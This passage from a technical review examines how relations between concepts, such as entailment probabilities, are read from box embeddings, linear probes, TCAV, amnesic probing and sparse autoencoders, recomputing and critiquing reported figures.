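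Six pairs are also too few to show how accurate the space is as a whole. A vocabulary of just 100 concepts has 9,900 ordered pairs, and Geng and Tang chose these six rather than drawing them at random. All six queries are for the probability of an attribute given a category. There are no queries in the other direction, such as the probability of "snow" given "white", and none between two categories or two attributes.

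Geng and Tang report an average divergence of 0.1172 for GQA, which suggests that many other pairs fit less well than those in the table. By the formula above, the divergence is 0.034 for "white" given "snow" and 0.004 for "old" given "building". If 0.1172 is an average over pairs with natural logarithms, it is more than three times the largest value in the table. A pair would have this divergence if the boxes returned 0.11 when the true value was 0, or about 0.27 when it was 0.5. A few very poor fits could also raise the average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

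### The CLEVR heat map

Geng and Tang present the CLEVR results as a heat map. The correct values are known without counting, because the program that generates the scenes picks each object's colour, shape, material and size independently and at random. Two concepts from the same family exclude each other, so the correct probability of "blue" given "red" is 0. Concepts from different families are independent, so the correct probability of "blue" given "cube" is 1/8, the same as the overall share of blue objects.

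The 15 concepts form 210 ordered pairs of different concepts. Of these, 66 are exclusive and the other 144 are independent.

Boxes can represent this pattern exactly in four dimensions. One dimension has eight equal slices for the colours, another has three for the shapes, and the last two have two each, one for the materials and the other for the sizes. Each concept's box takes up one slice in its own dimension and the full length of the others. The boxes for "blue" and "cube" then overlap in 1/24 of the space, and dividing by the volume of "cube", 1/3, gives a probability of 1/8 that a cube is blue. A good fit to CLEVR therefore shows that training can separate exclusive concepts, which the cones of Lai and Hockenmaier could not do. CLEVR contains no associations between categories and attributes, so a good fit does not show whether the space can store them.

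The heat map doesn't show the probabilities directly. Geng and Tang pass the values through a softmax within each attribute family. A softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides by the sum of the results, so that the new values add up to 1. The effect on the map depends on what goes into the softmax. If the inputs are the entailment probabilities themselves, even a perfect concept space produces these numbers:

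| Query | True probability | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| red given red | 1 | 0.28 |
| blue given red | 0 | 0.10 |
| blue given cube | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| cube given cube | 1 | 0.58 |
| sphere given cube | 0 | 0.21 |
| metal given metal | 1 | 0.73 |
| rubber given metal | 0 | 0.27 |
| metal given cube | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this case, certainty corresponds to a value of 0.28 for colours but 0.73 for materials, because there are more colours. A cube that is also a sphere, which is impossible, gets 0.21, while a blue cube, which is an ordinary object, gets only 0.125. Values can therefore be compared only within one family and for the same given concept.

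If the inputs are the logarithms of the probabilities, the softmax divides each probability by the total for its family. A perfect concept space would still give the right numbers, since the probabilities of the eight colours already add up to 1, but the division could hide errors in an imperfect one. For example, if the boxes returned 0.1 for every colour given "cube", the total would be 0.8, and the map would still show the correct 0.125 in every cell.

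Either way, the map can show which colour is most strongly associated with a shape, but readers can't use it to check the underlying probabilities. They would need the raw values next to the counts to do that, as in the GQA comparison.

Geng and Tang also use heat maps on their project page to compare projection models for images and for text in several languages. The entailment pattern is consistent across these inputs, although the models were trained independently. Since all the models learned to match the same concept boxes, the consistency shows that they learned the task, but it is not separate evidence that the relations stored in the boxes are correct.

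### A larger vocabulary from WordNet

To test a larger vocabulary, Geng and Tang fitted boxes to 10,765 nouns from WordNet. The average divergence was 0.1308, slightly worse than the 0.1172 for GQA, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the divergence depends on how many pairs have extreme rather than intermediate targets.

Geng and Tang describe the 10,765 nouns as the full set in WordNet, but WordNet 3.0 has 82,115 noun entries. The 838,073 pairs that Vendrov and colleagues extracted also support the larger number. They average about 10 general terms for each of 82,115 entries, but would average 78 for each of 10,765 nouns, far more than the number of levels in the hierarchy. The test therefore covers about 13 per cent of WordNet's nouns. It shows that the method can handle thousands of concepts at once, but not that it can handle the whole database.

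### Scoring every pair of bird concepts

Geng and Tang report no probe baseline for queries about pairs of concepts, and no query timings. Their results therefore show how closely boxes match counts, but not whether another way of reading the relations would have been less accurate or slower.

The system in *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) is earlier and partly comparable. It learns new visual concepts from as little as one picture and some sentences. It represents each concept as a box in 100 dimensions, and each object in a picture as a tiny box with sides of one millionth. An object counts as a vireo, a kind of small songbird, to the extent that its box lies inside the "vireo" box.

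Unlike Geng and Tang's system, Mei and colleagues' is trained without co-occurrence counts. It learns an initial set of concepts by answering questions about pictures, such as "Is there a white-eyed vireo?" A photograph of a white-eyed vireo should get a yes to both this question and "Is there a vireo?", so the photograph's tiny box has to lie inside both concept boxes. This tends to nest the concept boxes but doesn't guarantee it. Part of the "white-eyed vireo" box could stick out of the "vireo" box without causing a wrong answer, as long as no photograph lands there. An entailment query would still return less than 1, because it measures the whole volume of the "white-eyed vireo" box.

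Mei and colleagues tested the relations between concepts on a collection of 12,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They added the more general groups from a bird taxonomy, which brought the number of concepts to 366. The system learned 211 of these from questions and predicted the boxes for the other 155 from examples and sentences. They then computed the conditional probability for all pairs, about 134,000, and checked whether the pairs with high values were those in which one concept is a hypernym of the other.

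They repeated the test with two versions of the system that represent concepts as vectors. One scores a pair by dot product and the other by cosine similarity. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Representation | AUC for hypernym pairs | Accuracy on questions about new birds |
|---|---|---|
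| Boxes | 0.855 | 81.3% |
| Vectors, dot product | 0.638 | 74.1% |
| Vectors, cosine | 0.585 | 68.4% |

Boxes did clearly best, with an AUC of 0.855, but a false pair still outscored a true one in about one comparison out of seven. True pairs are also rare, at about 1 in 100 if each concept has three or four hypernyms. With that AUC, a cut-off could find 80 per cent of the true pairs while wrongly accepting 25 per cent of the false ones. Only about 3 per cent of the accepted pairs would then be real hypernym relations. The scores are good enough to rank candidates for someone to check, but not to accept pairs without checking.

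The comparison with vectors is uneven because both vector scores are symmetric, so an entailment and its reverse get the same value. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the vector spaces have no natural conditional probability for two concepts and were not trained for entailment.

Symmetry alone can't explain the size of the gap. A symmetric score that perfectly separated related from unrelated concepts and failed only on direction would still have an AUC of about 0.995. Each true pair would tie with the reversed pairs, but these make up only about 1 per cent of the false pairs. The vector versions scored far lower, so they mostly failed to give related concepts high scores in either direction. They learned to compare a concept with an object, and the test used the same formula to compare two concepts.

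A fairer test of the vectors would measure how often one concept's classifier gives a positive result on the photographs for which the other's does, because this uses the vectors for the task they were trained on. Mei and colleagues did not try this, so the result does not show that boxes outperform every way of extracting relations from latent vectors.

The system also receives some of the answers in its input. For a new concept, the input can include a sentence stating that several named birds, including the new one, "are a kind of vireos". The new bird's box can then end up inside the "vireo" box because of that sentence, rather than because the system inferred the relation from pictures. Only about a third of the ordered pairs consist entirely of concepts learned from questions alone. All three versions received the same kind of sentences, so this doesn't directly favour boxes, but the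 0.855 partly measures how well boxes retain a relation stated in the input.

Stated relations can also correct for misleading examples. Mei and colleagues tested this on CLEVR with examples in which every object that had one new concept also had another. If every cylinder shown is purple, a learner can't tell from the pictures alone whether "cylinder" refers to the shape or the colour. Accuracy was 69.7 per cent without extra sentences and 87.3 per cent with sentences that named other concepts of the same kind, such as "cube" and "sphere". A concept space fitted only to counts from these examples would give "purple" a probability of 1 for any cylinder.

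Accuracy also depends on how the relation is worded. "Red is a kind of colour" has the same form as "a vireo is a kind of bird", but a red object is not a colour. In one CLEVR test, Mei and colleagues got 71.3 per cent accuracy when they treated "colour" as a separate concept, and 88.4 per cent when they linked "red" directly to the other colours.

### Boxes for prompts

All these queries are limited to a fixed vocabulary of concepts that already have boxes. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for language model prompts by training an encoder that maps any prompt to a box. The aim is to identify the kinds of request that a language model handles badly.

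They define one prompt as entailing another if every response that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Any story that satisfies "write a romantic adventure story" also satisfies "write a romantic story", so the box for the first prompt should lie inside the box for the second. Queries work as they do for concepts, but a smaller box represents a more specific prompt, whereas in Geng and Tang's space it represents a rarer concept.

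The encoder starts from an existing language model that turns sentences into vectors. Two small added networks convert each vector into the centre and widths of a Gumbel box. Bhuiya and colleagues trained the encoder on about 203,000 examples. Some came from existing collections of sentence pairs and instructions. Others came from real prompts that the language model GPT-4.1 rewrote in steps, making each version more general than the last. This produced 20,000 ladders of 4 to 10 prompts.

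Training rewards the encoder for scoring true pairs higher than false ones. The scores are useful for ranking pairs, but they aren't based on counts of valid responses, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the responses to one prompt would satisfy the other. Unlike "white" given "snow", these pairs have no counted value to check the scores against.

Bhuiya and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways, and a different model did best in each. In 688 searches for a more specific version of a given prompt, boxes found a correct one 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for an ordinary vector model and 65.9 per cent for a model in hyperbolic space. But when the task was to tell a true relation from a false one within a small set of prompts, the hyperbolic model was right 97.8 per cent of the time and boxes 86.8 per cent. They suggest that searching a whole collection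 depends more on how the space is organised overall, which boxes capture better.

To look for weaknesses, the researchers grouped 500 prompts into a tree of clusters for each of 17 language models, using existing scores for the models' responses. A cluster counts as a weakness if its average score is in roughly the lowest quarter. Clusters built from boxes revealed 7.7 per cent more weaknesses than clusters built from vectors. On a measure that gives extra credit for larger clusters, boxes did 13.5 per cent better on average, but the results ranged from 63 per cent better for one model to 30 per cent worse for another, and boxes did worse for 4 of the 17. The box and vector trees also came from different clustering methods, which may explain some of the difference.

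The volume of a box was a better guide to difficulty than the length of the prompt. Scores tend to fall as prompts become more specific, and Bhuiya and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline for each model. Measuring specificity by volume instead of length brought the scores 45 per cent closer to the curve on average. On a second collection of prompts, the improvement was 18 per cent, and length worked better for 3 of the 16 models.

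People often disagree about which of two prompts is more specific. When four annotators judged whether the first prompt in each of 50 pairs was more, less or equally specific, any two annotators gave the same answer 45.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The tree built from boxes matched their combined judgement for 66.2 per cent of pairs, and the tree built from vectors for 37.2 per cent. Boxes therefore recover much more of the ordering people see than vectors do, although the annotators' disagreement makes it hard to say how accurate the boxes' ordering is.

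## Linear probes and what their accuracy shows

The usual way to look for a concept in a network without concept boxes is to train a linear probe on its latent vectors. Alain and Bengio set out the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the probes separated the classes better at each deeper layer, and attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

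### Training a probe

To train a probe for "striped", a researcher needs labelled photographs and the latent vector h that one layer of the network computes for each. The network itself does not change. Logistic regression fits a list of weights w and a constant b to these vectors, so that

P(striped|h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h is the dot product. Fitting raises the probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels.

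Suppose the latent vectors have only two entries, and training yields w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. A photograph with the vector (2, 1) gets a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82. A photograph with the vector (0.5, 1) gets a score of −0.75 and a probability of 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies the first as striped and the second as not striped.

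The researcher then measures accuracy on photographs held out of training. If 90 per cent of them show nothing striped, a probe that always outputs "no" is 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy means little unless it is compared with this baseline or measured on equal numbers of photographs with and without stripes. Real latent vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and some of these can match the labels by coincidence. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

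### Concept activation vectors

The latent vectors to which a probe gives a probability of exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary perpendicular to w. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) scale w to a length of 1 and call the result a concept activation vector. In the example, this vector is about (0.95, −0.32).

TCAV is a method for testing whether a concept affects a network's output. For a photograph of a zebra, the gradient g lists how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes as each entry of the latent vector increases. The dot product of g with the concept vector v is the photograph's sensitivity to the concept. If g is (0.4, 0.2), the sensitivity to "striped" is about 0.32, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

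The TCAV score lies between 0 and 1 and has a direction, but it is not an entailment probability. If a network recognised zebras only by their shape, P(striped|zebra) would still be 1, but there would be no reason to expect a high TCAV score for stripes.

Even a random set of photographs yields a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This filter removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras. Among the concepts that passed, "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network. Geng and Tang want to find this kind of association with their queries about "monarch", but Kim and colleagues measure it from the network's own output.

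In a controlled test, Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs and made some of the captions wrong. They trained four networks on photographs with different shares of wrong captions, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed the results of this test. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable.

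### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may be accurate because the latent vectors represent the concept in a simple form, or because the probe is flexible enough to learn the task from almost any detailed description of the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests which explanation holds by training the same probes on random labels.

The main task was to label each word in 39,832 English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun, using latent vectors from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had one randomly drawn tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random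 ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and more than 20 points on random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

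Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but has only one tag in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5 per cent on random tags and looked the least selective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that latent vectors contain no information about random labels. This is a good objection, because a vector that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its random tag.

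Researchers still use control tasks, and the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes them in its account of probing. More recent controls can target a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a latent vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

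### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the latent vectors. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs:

bits = −Σ log₂ P(correct label|h)

For a yes-or-no concept, encoding each label takes 1 bit with a probe that has learned nothing. If "striped" is correct in the example above, encoding that label takes 0.29 bits, because the probe gave it a probability of 0.82.

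The receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send. One way to account for the probe's complexity is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it as the data grow. If a few examples are enough to learn the concept, most of the labels take few bits to send.

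Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the layer of ELMo that represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3 per cent) than for real ones (93.7 per cent). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

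They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on the first of these layers in the trained model and 95.7 per cent in the random one, so a probe can exceed 95 per cent accuracy even on an untrained layer. The description lengths differed more, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

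### Removing a concept

A concept can be easy to decode from a layer and still have no effect on what the network does next. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for an effect by removing the concept from the latent vectors and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

The removal uses the probe's own direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In the "striped" example, this turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1) into (0.35, 1.05). The dot product with w is then 0 for both, so the probe gives them the same probability. A new probe may still find another direction that predicts the label. Elazar and colleagues therefore keep training probes and removing their directions until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

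They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent. The table gives all figures in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
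| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small number for a correlation. The result also depends on the task. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing information about phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9, a slightly larger drop than random removal caused.

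Repeated removal can also destroy unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment and needed to remove 765 directions to erase the 45 parts of speech. BERT's latent vectors have only 768 entries, so the random control left almost nothing and did even more damage than the real removal. They then tried two methods that remove 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65 per cent with one and 71 per cent with the other, while random removal left it at about 94 per cent. BERT does use parts of speech in this task, but the original fall to 12 per cent greatly exaggerated how much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

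Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept, and should confirm those hypotheses by other means, such as interventions. *Amnesic Probing* is one such intervention, although it removes only the information a linear probe can find. Some recent studies do both. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) checks that the probes' directions affect the models' answers, and compares the probes' accuracy with the models'. The comparison separates perceptual failures from cognitive failures, in which a model answers wrongly even though a probe can decode the concept.

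### How much data a probe needs

One of the main drawbacks of probing is that it needs labelled examples. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) measured how many are needed, using eight image networks and five kinds of probe, two of them linear. With 250 examples, probes reached on average 97.3 per cent of their best measured performance. Probes for concepts relevant to the network's task needed fewer examples and performed better than probes for irrelevant concepts, so accuracy gives some information about what training has encouraged a network to represent.

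Systematic label errors reduced performance more than random ones. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random reduced performance by 9.3 per cent. In a collection of bird photographs, 18.2 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and nearly all of these marked an absent feature as present. Training on the original labels reduced performance by 13.1 per cent. Such errors would also distort the counts on which a concept space is based.

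Some concepts are too rare to provide 250 examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used 1 to 10 positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Probes on larger language models tended to need fewer positive examples. They caution that spam is an easy concept for current models, so the result may not carry over to subtler concepts.

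When a linear probe fails, a more flexible one may not help. *PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on three language models. The neural networks also performed close to chance on the concepts that were hard for the linear probes.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concept that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite each latent vector as a sum of a few features. Researchers then work out what the features stand for, or train a probe on them instead of the original vector.

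So far, sparse autoencoders have not made single concepts easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them on more than 100 datasets, and they did worse overall than probes trained directly on latent vectors. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the autoencoders seemed to have an advantage when the 2025 study combined features from several words of a text, but this advantage shrank once ordinary probes could also learn how much weight to give each word.

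On real models, nobody knows the full list of features that an autoencoder should find. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial latent vectors built from known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Part of this gap is due to the probes being trained on the correct labels, which the autoencoder didn't have. A linear probe remains the stronger tool for a concept that someone can already name and label.

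### What a single probe leaves out

Theory also suggests that linear probes should work on language models. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model's latent vector is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of P(concept|text), plus a constant. One assumption is that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts apply. If the theorem holds for real models, a linear method can recover these probabilities from the vector. However, each probability is conditional on a text rather than on another concept.

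Suppose a researcher has two perfect probes, one for "striped" and one for "zebra". In 1,000 safari photographs, 100 show something striped, and 90 of those show a zebra, so P(zebra|striped) is 0.9. In 1,000 photographs from a clothes shop, 100 show something striped and none shows a zebra, so the probability is 0. The probes have the same weights and accuracy in both cases, so the weights alone do not determine how likely a striped thing is to be a zebra. That probability also depends on which photographs the researcher runs through the network.

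## Recovering relations between concepts from latent vectors

The simplest way to get the probability of "zebra" given "striped" from latent vectors is to run a probe for each concept over a chosen set of photographs and calculate what fraction of those classified as striped are also classified as zebras. Other methods compare the directions that represent the two concepts, or train a new classifier on pairs of vectors. If any of these methods gives a usable answer, Geng and Tang are wrong to suggest that such questions may be infeasible in latent spaces.

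### Counting how often two probes fire together

The co-firing rate of concept A given concept B is the share of inputs triggering B's detector that also trigger A's. Young and colleagues computed a conditional probability of the same form, using captions instead of detector outputs.

In an invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 4,060 show an animal, including 100 that show a dog. The "animal" probe classifies every photograph correctly. The "dog" probe detects 90 of the 100 dog photographs, but it also fires on 99 photographs without a dog, 40 of which show another animal.

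| | "Dog" probe fires | "Dog" probe silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" probe fires | 130 | 3,930 | 4,060 |
| "Animal" probe silent | 59 | 5,881 | 5,940 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The co-firing rate of "animal" given "dog" is 130/189, or 0.69, and the rate of "dog" given "animal" is 130/4,060, or 0.03. The rate depends on the order of the concepts, as an entailment probability should, but 0.69 is far below the correct value of 1. The "dog" probe classifies 98.9 per cent of the photographs correctly, but dogs are so rare that more than half of its positive results are mistakes.

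A stricter cut-off can raise the rate. If it left the probe with 60 dogs and 5 mistakes, 2 of them other animals, the rate would rise to 62/65, or 0.95, but it would describe only the dogs with the highest scores. The kind of mistake also affects the rate. A real "dog" probe would probably confuse dogs with wolves more often than with cars, and such mistakes leave the rate for "animal" close to 1.

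### Activation coverage in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders supply detectors for concepts that nobody has labelled. The encoder turns a latent vector x into a long list of activations f(x), most of them 0, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the rest:

f(x) = σ(W_e(x − b)), x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

The function σ removes most of the activations, for example by keeping only the k largest. Each remaining activation multiplies its feature's decoder vector, which is a column of W_d. Training reduces the squared distance between x and the rebuilt vector x̂. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. On average, 32 to 80 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word).

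Researchers look for hierarchies among such features by computing what Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. For a general "parent" feature p and a specific "child" feature c, it is

coverage = (tokens with both p and c active) / (tokens with c active)

The coverage of feature c by feature p is the fraction of c's activations on which p also fires. Earlier work treated p as the parent of c if coverage exceeded a chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues show that p can fire every time c does even when the two features are unrelated.

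In one of their autoencoders, a feature with no apparent meaning was active on 20 per cent of tokens. Most of the rarer, interpretable features were active only on tokens where this one was active too, so it looked like their parent. Comparing its coverage with chance doesn't expose the problem, because it would cover only about 20 per cent of an unrelated feature's tokens by chance, and it covered all the tokens of most of these features.

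Another feature responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". As expected, it had full coverage of two more specific time features, but it also had full coverage of a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only weakly active on the political words, but coverage counts any activation above 0. Taking the strength of activations into account might not fix this. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of a related measure, and the best one treated features as either on or off.

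Their own repair adds a check on the decoder vectors. They train a linear probe to distinguish tokens on which the child feature is active from all other tokens, and take the probe's weight vector d* as the true direction of the child concept. With all vectors scaled to a length of 1, the reconstruction score is

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

If the dot products are 0.6 for the child and 0.3 for the parent, the score is 0.3. If the parent is unrelated and its dot product is 0.02, the score falls to 0.02. In the time example, the two related children scored high and the political one much lower. The feature without a meaning had low dot products for all ten children tested.

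This check can't replace coverage. For example, the probe for a feature that detects "Monday" was closer in direction to a feature for number prefixes, such as "Mon" and "Poly", than to the general time feature. Relying on the decoder vectors alone would have made "number prefix" the parent of "Monday".

Cao and colleagues then designed an autoencoder to meet both conditions. Each feature below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is. This makes coverage 1 for every assigned pair, regardless of what the language model represents, so evidence for a relation has to come from the decoder vectors. Judged by those vectors, the new autoencoder contained substantially more valid pairs than earlier designs, although some of its assigned pairs failed.

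### Feature absorption

Co-firing rates can also miss real relations. This happens in feature absorption, when a general feature stops responding to specific cases that have their own features. Cao and colleagues give the example of a feature for female names such as "Mary", "Lily" and "Jane". If the autoencoder also learns a feature for "Lily", activating both for that name uses two of the few activations available. Training therefore tends to turn the general feature into "female name except Lily". The co-firing rate of "female name" given "Lily" falls towards 0, although the correct probability is 1, so an entailment looks like mutual exclusion.

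Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both concepts and features as sets of inputs. For each concept, they list the features that are active on all its inputs. If one concept is more general than another, it has more inputs, so its list is the same or shorter.

Suppose a collection contains the names Mary, Jane, Lily and Paul. Without absorption, feature F1 is active on the three female names and F2 only on Lily. The list of features active on every female name is F1, and the list for Lily is F1 and F2. The first list is contained in the second, as it should be if "Lily" entails "female name". With absorption, F1 is active only on Mary and Jane. No feature is active on all three female names, so the list for "female name" is empty, and the smallest set the features can mark out that contains those names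 is the whole collection, including Paul. The sets that the features can mark out, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice, and absorption removes "female name" from it.

The same framework shows why a feature's label can mislead. One feature might be active on every tiger and also on every car. A search for features that cover "tiger" would find it, but its co-firing rates would reflect tigers and cars together. Some specific concepts cannot have their own feature. In a common type of autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, as with a linear probe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that one such feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. If the latent vectors for dogs are surrounded by those for other animals, no such boundary exists, so no single feature can isolate dogs.

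Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. They work out when this is the cheaper code. In their model, each specific concept, such as "apple" or "pear", has a vector made of a direction shared by all fruit plus a direction of its own with length α. All these directions are perpendicular. An input contains k of the concepts, and each active feature costs λ. Using k specific features rebuilds the input exactly and costs λk. Using only the general feature costs λ for the activation and α²k for the error. The general feature is therefore cheaper when

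λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and three fruits, the threshold for λ is 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with the specific features and 1.25 with the general one, so "fruit" replaces the three. At λ = 0.3, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so the specific features remain. If the input contains only one fruit, the specific feature always gives the lower loss.

When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, the switch occurred about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. They also tested public autoencoders for the language model Pythia-160m on families of WordNet nouns. For each family, they measured how much more closely the autoencoder's features matched the general term than the specific ones. On families not used to design the test, the rank correlation between this gap and the predicted order was −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another, after controlling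 for family size. The negative sign matches the prediction, but they had preregistered a different test, on individual prompts, and replaced it after finding that family size dominated the scores.

Absorption may depend on the size of the autoencoder. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. In hierarchies of word prefixes, geography and species, both general and specific concepts were easiest to recover at the two largest sizes. Some general features became harder to find as the autoencoder grew, then returned at a larger size. They stress that this requires choosing the number of active features well. A low co-firing rate in a single autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

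A supervised probe for "female name" avoids absorption if its training examples include people called Lily, so probes are safer for counting when labels exist. Autoencoders are more useful for finding pairs of concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

### Right angles between general and specific concepts

Counting requires a collection of inputs for every answer. Comparing the directions of two concepts does not, once someone has estimated the directions.

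Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent a hierarchy through right angles. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the reasoning. Changing a vector from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal it represents without changing how likely it is to represent an animal at all. The part that makes a concept more specific should therefore be perpendicular to the general concept. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, write the condition as

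(v_child − v_parent) · v_parent = 0

For example, if "animal" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1), subtracting "animal" from "dog" gives (0, 1). Its dot product with "animal" is 0, so the condition holds for "a dog is a kind of animal". Swapping the roles gives (0, −1) · (2, 1) = −1, so the condition fails for "an animal is a kind of dog". By Pythagoras' theorem, the more specific concept always has the longer vector. Like an order embedding, the condition is asymmetric but doesn't measure degrees of entailment.

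Nava and Wyart show that much of this geometry can arise without any special mechanism for hierarchy. They observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur near each other in text. From this they prove that the main directions of variation in word vectors should separate broad groups first and finer ones later. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the direction that splits plants from animals comes before those that split flowers from trees and birds from fish. They find this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from nearby words, and in the output vocabulary vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

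Latent geometry can reflect which words occur together in text, and Geng and Tang's boxes can reflect which labels occur together on objects. The two are therefore more alike than Geng and Tang's contrast between stored and implicit knowledge suggests.

### An inclusion score built from attributes

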